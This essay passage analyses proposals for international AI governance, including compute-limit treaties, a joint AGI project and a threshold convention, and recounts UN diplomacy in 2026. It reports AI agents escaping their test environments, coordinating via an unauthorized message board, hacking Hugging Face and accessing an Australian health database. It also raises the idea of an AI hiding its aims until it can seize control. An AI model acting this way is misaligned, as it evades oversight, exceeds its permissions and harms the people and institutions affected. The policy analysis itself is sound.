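In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty meant to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the delay.

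The treaty's limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must report their plans in advance, open their code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. They may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
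- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for further training of a model that predates the treaty.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit of 10^24 operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

Because nobody can count a data center's operations from outside, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, they would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Companies would still own the chips, but inspectors would continuously monitor their use, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Governments would also track every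 new AI chip from the factory. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty.

Limits on computing alone would not work for long. If past trends continue, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability will fall by two thirds every year. After just over four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take fewer than 10^22, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better AI chips and into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

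The treaty would treat states very unequally. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would have to decide unanimously, and it could amend the treaty for all members. If a country such as India or France joined without a Council seat, it could reject new rules only by leaving. The head of the treaty's technical body could also tighten the limits immediately for thirty days.

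The United States and China would keep much more control. A surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the Council's consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single state such a veto. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore depend on inspectors at declared sites, each country's spies, whistleblowers promised asylum, and ultimately the threat of force.

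Enforcement would escalate. A state suspected of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb AI facilities, even in a country outside the treaty. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website allows this on much the same terms. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a nuclear-armed state might well break that promise if its own data centers were the target.

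A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would keep a state from lawfully leaving with its AI data centers intact, the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its plutonium. Other members could still attack a state that had left if it later tried to build superintelligence.

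Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign the full treaty, so they outline a gradual path to it. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In these early steps, they would give up little more than some secrecy. After that, they would negotiate limits, test ways of checking them, and then adopt the full treaty.

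Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make the full treaty harder to enforce. AI chips will spread, and governments may build secret data centers. Once AI can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. The gradual path is easier to accept, but it could delay the full treaty until it is too late for it to work.

Secret small-scale research is the treaty's weakest point. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Monitoring under the treaty would begin only above 16 H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find such small groups of chips.

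Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at a large scale, so researchers who wanted to advance the technology would need more chips, which would make them easier to detect. The paper lists 28 possible safeguards, including interviews, search warrants and AI that reviews companies' code. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations would take at least 42 years instead of four.

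That would make the treaty workable, but the estimate is least reliable if AI does the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden project could then copy its AI researchers, although it would still need chips to run them.

Another objection is that centralizing chips and tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is very distant, the surveillance would do harm for years and prevent little.

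### An exit that governments can use

Finke assumes a similar limit on computing but asks how it should end. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China sign an agreement, none of them can switch off another's chips, and a violator mainly risks its reputation. Finke argues that signatories are more likely to violate such an agreement if it leaves them too little sovereignty, especially because their views on AI may change quickly.

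Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government that wanted to leave would have to give up its chips, so it might keep them and cheat instead. If it would lose 100 units by leaving and 300 by being caught cheating, it would do better to cheat whenever inspectors had less than a one-in-three chance of catching it. Making exit easier would reduce the temptation to cheat, but it would also give the other members less time to respond when a state left.

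Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit mainly by how well they track the real risk. Next in importance come how much sovereignty they preserve, how easily governments can verify them, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. The main options do well on different counts:

- A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents. But AI may still be dangerous on that date, and companies could spend the time preparing to race again.
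- A period without AI accidents is also easy to verify. But it would not show that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.
- Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the risk best, but someone has to judge it. Governments might reject an expert council's verdict because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or more worried about unemployment.

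Finke would therefore adopt the limit first and settle the conditions later. A new organization would propose conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice. The fastest-built leading data center took about four months, so a signatory could leave before an outsider finished building one.

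One objection is that a government could end the limit by refusing to agree to anything, even if AI was still dangerous. Finke wants governments to approve the conditions because they might otherwise be too strict or too lax, and suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide if unanimity looks unlikely. This would stop a minor state from blocking agreement, but the United States or China could still leave. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits instead continue if governments can't agree. A state that wants to race can wait out a deadline, but it has more reason to cheat if the limit is indefinite.

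### A joint project to build AGI

MacAskill proposes that governments build AGI together, partly to prevent the first project to build it from becoming a world government controlled by one country. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes his draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join.

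The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members could not train their own models with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved and could check that these models would not automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, because MacAskill wants to control who builds AGI, while Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building it.

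The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent of the shares between them, and countries that followed the rules would receive 10 percent. Other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes.

Major decisions, such as what values to give the AGI and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's explanation of the plan also requires consent from two thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could block such a decision. His draft treaty omits this second requirement. Without it, the United States could outvote all the other founders with the help of newer members who hold 15 percent of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it would remove much of the founders' protection.

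The founders would have other checks on the United States. Half the project's computing power would be outside American territory, all the founders would have access to kill switches, and each would hold part of the encrypted models if the technology allowed it. Outside countries that did not train large models would get access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

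A project with a monopoly on AGI could become dangerously powerful. It would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise fund, so AGI would arrive sooner. MacAskill answers that a clear lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and that democratic partners would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. He admits the membership is unjust to most of the world's people but thinks a more equal arrangement may not be feasible.

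The kill switches would check an American takeover only if foreign officials noticed it and acted before engineers disconnected the switches. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but he thinks governments may suddenly want such a plan and should have a good one available.

### Shares in place of a treaty

Bostrom's open global investment model would take far less from states. One or more companies would develop AGI under their host government's laws, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host, probably the United States, could still regulate the companies and block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Putting data centers in several countries would discourage the host from breaking that promise, because other governments could seize the ones on their territory.

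Bostrom prefers relying on property rights because courts already protect them and powerful people benefit from them, whereas a new global body would start with no support. Ownership would be very unequal, but he argues that a national American project would be even more so. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is maximum inequality, he puts world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would have none.

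The model's main weakness is military. If AGI could make one country dominant, the United States might refuse to export it, and dividends would not reassure China. Bostrom replies that rivals would have even more reason to build their own AGI if the United States ran a national project, and that governments could add arms control agreements to his model. The comparison is fair, but only those agreements would then limit a race between the two countries. Foreign shareholders' votes at company meetings could not stop an American government that was willing to break its promises.

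### A convention at an agreed threshold

MacAskill's other proposal would leave most decisions until AI is more advanced. In a second note for Forethought, he tries to fix in advance how governments will recognize the critical period:

1. Experts define a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Measures of AI ability, investment and economic growth serve as guides, but a panel of leading experts decides when AI has crossed it.
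2. The United States promises in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month at that point.
3. During the month, it hosts a convention. Other countries that verifiably pause can send delegates, although the United States would probably still have the final say.
4. The delegates draft treaties on AI and its consequences, including new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They can extend the convention if they need longer.

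The threshold has to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and before any country can ignore threats from the others, but late enough for politicians to see what is coming and for AI to help them deliberate. There may be no such moment, because only AI that is already dangerous may convince politicians. Scher and colleagues would set low limits now because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous.

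AI research is also being automated gradually, which makes it hard to say when an intelligence explosion starts. In June 2026, Scher wrote that leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, though people remained important. MacAskill thinks an official threshold would help by turning this gradual change into one clear event that politicians could respond to. The panel's choice of date would still be partly arbitrary, and companies that wanted to avoid a pause would have reason to withhold or dispute the evidence.

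The panel also needs time. Suppose its data are two months old, it takes a month to decide, and delegates need another month to assemble. The convention would then start four months after AI crossed the threshold. That would be soon enough if governments had a year to act, but too late if they had three months. MacAskill concedes that the plan would fail if AI transformed research within days or weeks, but he thinks this very unlikely and expects the change to take months or a few years. He adds that the pause could start immediately if it were agreed in advance.

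The panel could act sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but would raise more false alarms. If it reviewed the evidence every three months, with a 3 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46 percent chance of raising at least one within five years. The world could tolerate an unnecessary month's pause, but governments might ignore the next warning. A commenter on the proposal feared a premature declaration too, but also feared that governments might wait for an explosion that never came while dangers from gradual progress accumulated.

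A month is very little time to write treaties on so many subjects. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish the UN Charter, and the great powers had already drafted much of it. MacAskill replies that a planned convention would encourage governments and researchers to prepare texts early, as the drafters of national constitutions often do.

The pause itself would take little from the United States. Finke assumed in July 2026 that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a month's pause would use up a seventh of that lead, or a third if the lead were only three months. It is less clear why the United States would obey the treaties afterward, once AI had made it much stronger. MacAskill says it might choose to, or the treaties could require countries to develop AI jointly from then on. Other countries couldn't safely rely on goodwill, so they would need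 inspectors and shared control in place before the pause ended, while they could still withhold chipmaking equipment.

The threshold would work better if it triggered limits that governments had already negotiated than if it started negotiations, because the agreement could then still be useful if the panel were a few months late.

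## Whether governments would accept limits in time

None of these plans for AI can work if the United States opposes them, and the halt and the five-year limit also need China's support. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". But governments sometimes accept an institution soon after rejecting it, and political scientists have tried to explain when this happens.

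### When institutions become easier to change

Institutions are usually hard to change because people get used to them and plan around them. A *critical juncture* interrupts this stability. In a 2007 article in *World Politics*, the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen define it as a relatively short time with a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome. The time is short relative to how long the results last, so a two-month conference could be a critical juncture if its treaty lasted fifty years.

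A crisis can be a critical juncture for one institution but not for another. Covid-19 made a pandemic treaty possible but did not affect the Security Council's veto. Capoccia and Kelemen also count near misses as critical junctures, meaning cases in which decision-makers seriously considered a change and rejected it when they could have chosen otherwise. To identify a juncture, a historian should therefore examine the options people had at the time as well as the changes that lasted.

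A critical juncture concerns how free governments are to adopt a limit, whereas the critical period of premise 2 concerns how much the limit would achieve. If the danger peaks when political conditions prevent change, states will be unable to adopt the limits they need.

American policy on AI seems to depend partly on who is president. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes that the United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) reports that nine months later Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and any attempt by international organizations to control it centrally. The 2024 election was close, so historians may one day conclude that governments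 narrowly missed a chance to adopt limits by 2026. But convening a meeting is much easier than admitting inspectors, which no American president has offered to do for AI.

### Why a leading state might bind itself

The strongest state has sometimes led in creating institutions that restrain it, even though it has the most freedom to lose. G. John Ikenberry's book *After Victory* (2001) explains this by looking at the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A great war discredits the old rules and leaves one state much stronger than the others. That state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that bind it too.

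The winner can have reason to bind itself because it knows its lead will shrink. Rules adopted at the height of its power can protect its interests later, and it needs less coercion if others accept its leadership. The weaker states accept the rules as protection from both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make more believable promises to follow such rules, since foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

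The political scientist Randall Schweller objected that fear of the Soviet Union explains the Western order after 1945 better than American restraint does. The Soviet Union also stayed outside the most binding parts of that order. An AI agreement would have to bind the leading state to its main rival, which is harder than binding it to its allies.

Ikenberry's argument still gives a useful test, because a leading state gains from restraint only if it expects others to catch up. Suppose an American government scores how well each of the next four decades would go for it, from 0 to 1. Without limits, it gets 0.9 in each decade when it leads and 0.3 in each decade after others catch up. With limits, it gets 0.7 in the first decade and 0.6 in each later one, for a total of 2.5. If its lead would last only one decade, refusing limits would give it a total of 1.8, so it should accept them. If its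 lead would last all four, refusing would give it 3.6. If these are the only two possibilities, it should refuse when it thinks the longer lead is more than about 39 percent likely.

That calculation leaves out catastrophe. If an unrestrained race also had a 20 percent chance of ending in extinction at the start, and limits removed that risk, the government should refuse only if a lasting lead was more than about 74 percent likely. Officials who expect to win and doubt the danger have little reason to accept limits. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the 2025 speech, says the speech's message is that America will lead the world in AI "in perpetuity".

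A shock, uncertainty about who will be strongest, and a leader who gains from restraint can make agreement easier. Agreement becomes harder when fear fades, as it did during the pandemic negotiations, or when one side becomes confident of winning. A change of government can make agreement easier or harder.

### What governments offered in 2026

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July, a group of AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that 128 of 194 statements in September's UN General Debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

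Company leaders had also become more willing to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked developers to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators full access. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

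On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. It calls for companies to adopt mandatory testing before they release a model, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a threshold of ability. This is more cautious than the "binding" measures that AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging. Thirteen signers were European and others led Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Australia, but none represented a permanent member of the Security Council.

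Two days later, under a French chairman, the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

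*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), describes the other permanent members' positions. Britain's foreign secretary said that only regulation would let people enjoy AI's full benefits. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus. So even if the United States changed its mind, Russia could veto a binding decision by the Council. However, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would not need the Council's approval for an agreement between themselves.

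| Government or official | Position in autumn 2026 | Strongest limit supported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dialogue without global governance | A channel with China for AI incidents |
| China | Cooperation through the UN | Oversight within the UN, on terms it has not spelled out |
| Russia | National controls | Talks that proceed by consensus |
| France | Common rules under the UN | A global governance mechanism |
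| The 22 leaders | Mandatory testing and shared incident reports | Perhaps an institution that enables verification |
| UN Secretary-General | A global framework within a year | Independent oversight |

China's stated support for the UN is hard to test. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty. A UN body would suit China better than a coalition led by Washington, because China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. But Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) notes that neither China nor the United States backed the leaders' call.

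China can also praise oversight with little risk as long as the United States is certain to refuse it. Chinese leaders have not had to say publicly whether foreign inspectors could enter their data centers. An American offer to open one data center in exchange for access to a Chinese one would reveal more about China's position than speeches do.

The two governments did reach a narrow agreement at a summit in Washington that week. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says the agreement sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's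 Foreign Ministry confirmed a mechanism for AI incidents. The ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Until that is settled, the channel falls short of a duty to report. It could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, a quick explanation might keep China from treating the intrusion as an attack.

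Later meetings added little. On 9 November, several governments and companies joined the Paris Call, set out in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Next Web reported that month that the call had no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China had signed it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Trump warned against stifling innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control.

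António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). On 24 November, he told the Security Council that "credible and independent oversight" was needed, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He also asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks.

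Guterres will step down after a decade in office, before the deadline he set. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his successor will therefore have to lead most of the negotiations. Governments could adopt a text at a session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance planned for 2027. The General Assembly could approve a framework without American support, but its resolution would not bind the United States.

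### The American case

The best American argument against limits is that if the United States slowed down and China secretly continued, Americans might come under the control of a government they could not vote out or deter. This fear is reasonable because inspectors may be unable to find research that uses small groups of chips. It justifies refusing to stop before verification works, but it is also a strong reason to develop verification. At the September meeting, Amodei asked governments to build systems that would let them check one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

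Americans also have reasons to distrust a global body. Many UN members do not hold free elections, and their governments would help choose the body's officials and rules. An agency that inspected data centers could learn commercial secrets, and a narrow safety mandate could grow into control over speech or trade. Treaties outside trade and finance have often had no measurable effect. Americans could reasonably fear that the United States would obey an agreement that others ignored.

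Voters cannot remove an international inspector the way they can remove a president who regulates AI badly. If a global rule blocked a medical advance, the patients who suffered would have no obvious politician to blame. But a treaty can still leave voters some control, because the Senate can debate it and a right to withdraw lets a later government change course.

Trump has mostly made a different argument. He has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said that the people who warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Even if those people had been wrong about the climate, that would be very weak evidence about AI. If Trump really believes there is no danger, better inspections will not persuade him to accept limits, because he will see no reason to inspect anything.

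But his administration does interfere with AI companies. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration held up the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House is willing to restrain AI developers when it controls the restraint, so it objects mainly to outside authority. It might therefore accept a reciprocal agreement with China more readily than a UN agency. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argues that only the administration and its allies want development to accelerate without government ground rules.

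### Countries that share the danger

The argument about voters looks different from outside the United States, because an American government can be fully accountable to its own citizens and still impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so if an American system killed everyone, about 96 percent of the dead would have had no vote in the elections that decided how to regulate it.

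Australia has already had a mild version of this problem. On the day of the Security Council meeting, two days after signing the leaders' call, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Information Age reported in November that the breach had happened in June and the government did not learn of it until September. Australian voters could punish their own ministers for weak security, but they had no control over OpenAI's tests or when it reported the breach.

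Smaller states also want a share of the benefits. The 22 leaders asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", and for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluators. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports similar worries about digital inequality at the Council's 2025 debate. The requests for oversight and access are compatible, since a country without its own evaluators has to rely on what American or Chinese companies tell it about their models.

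The UN gives small states a platform but little power over the great ones. The Stimson Center observes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Guterres told the Council that most states "have had little say" in technologies that will shape their futures.

One objection is that an equal vote for every state would also be unfair. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with over 1.4 billion, and some governments would use their votes to protect their rulers. These problems are a good reason to weight votes or limit the agenda, but they do not justify giving the people outside two countries no say. States could start with a right to be warned promptly when a foreign AI system enters their networks, which would not require a world vote on how anyone develops AI.

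Smaller states also have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch prime minister signed the call. Governments of large markets could ban the sale of untested models. But a ban would not cover models a company uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped during testing. Threatening to withhold chip machines would be more effective, but it could provoke American retaliation, and few small states would risk that alone.

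### Waiting for a disaster

If fear makes governments more willing to agree, a disaster that killed many people might persuade them to accept limits when speeches have not. A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that required them to report such accidents quickly, and the Soviet Union signed it.

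Chernobyl ended the idea that a nuclear accident was a purely domestic matter, but governments accepted only mild limits as a result. They did not let an international body close unsafe reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, relies instead on governments reviewing one another's reports.

A frightening crisis can increase both cooperation and rivalry. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet leaders also concluded that they had backed down because they were weaker, and spent years expanding their missile forces. The United States and China could likewise respond to an AI disaster by both signing an agreement and racing to build stronger AI for defense.

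Cooperation would depend largely on whom people blamed. Governments would cooperate more easily after an obvious accident that hurt both countries than after a cyberattack that one suspected the other of ordering. AI makes blame hard to assign, because an agent acting against its developer's wishes may leave the same traces as one following orders. The incident channel could help governments distinguish the two, if each side trusted the other's explanation.

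The incidents of 2026 were mild warnings, and governments' response to them was mixed. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) describes growing pressure from lawmakers, regulators and UN officials. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, the Council had met and the two leading powers had agreed on a channel. But the American government still rejected global governance, as it had a year earlier. A worse incident might change its position, but nobody knows how much worse it would have to be.

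Waiting for a warning disaster is a poor plan. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a warning disaster and a 0.5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. The warning disaster would have an 80 percent chance of coming first. If it then had an even chance of leading to adequate limits, waiting would have a 40 percent chance of success, after a disaster that might have killed millions. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year that the opportunity to adopt limits ends, perhaps because one country gains an unbeatable lead. The chance of the warning disaster coming first would fall to 16 percent, and the chance of waiting succeeding would fall to 8 percent.

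Governments that accept limits only after a disaster may act too late, because some catastrophes may not be preceded by a smaller one. The first escape of a certain kind of virus could be the fatal one, and an AI system might avoid doing anything alarming until it could seize control.

Near misses can serve as warnings without anyone dying, but only if people hear about them. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 stayed secret for years, so it could not change anyone's policy at the time. At the September meeting, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio all asked for better international reporting of AI incidents, as the 22 leaders had. Such reports need not reveal how close a rival is to a more powerful system, information that can make a race more dangerous.

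Governments can also prepare texts before they are willing to sign them. Negotiators drafted the 1986 convention quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. Negotiators could now agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, and engineers from rival countries could test inspection methods in a few data centers. Neither step requires the American government to accept global governance, and both would shorten the negotiations if a later government did.
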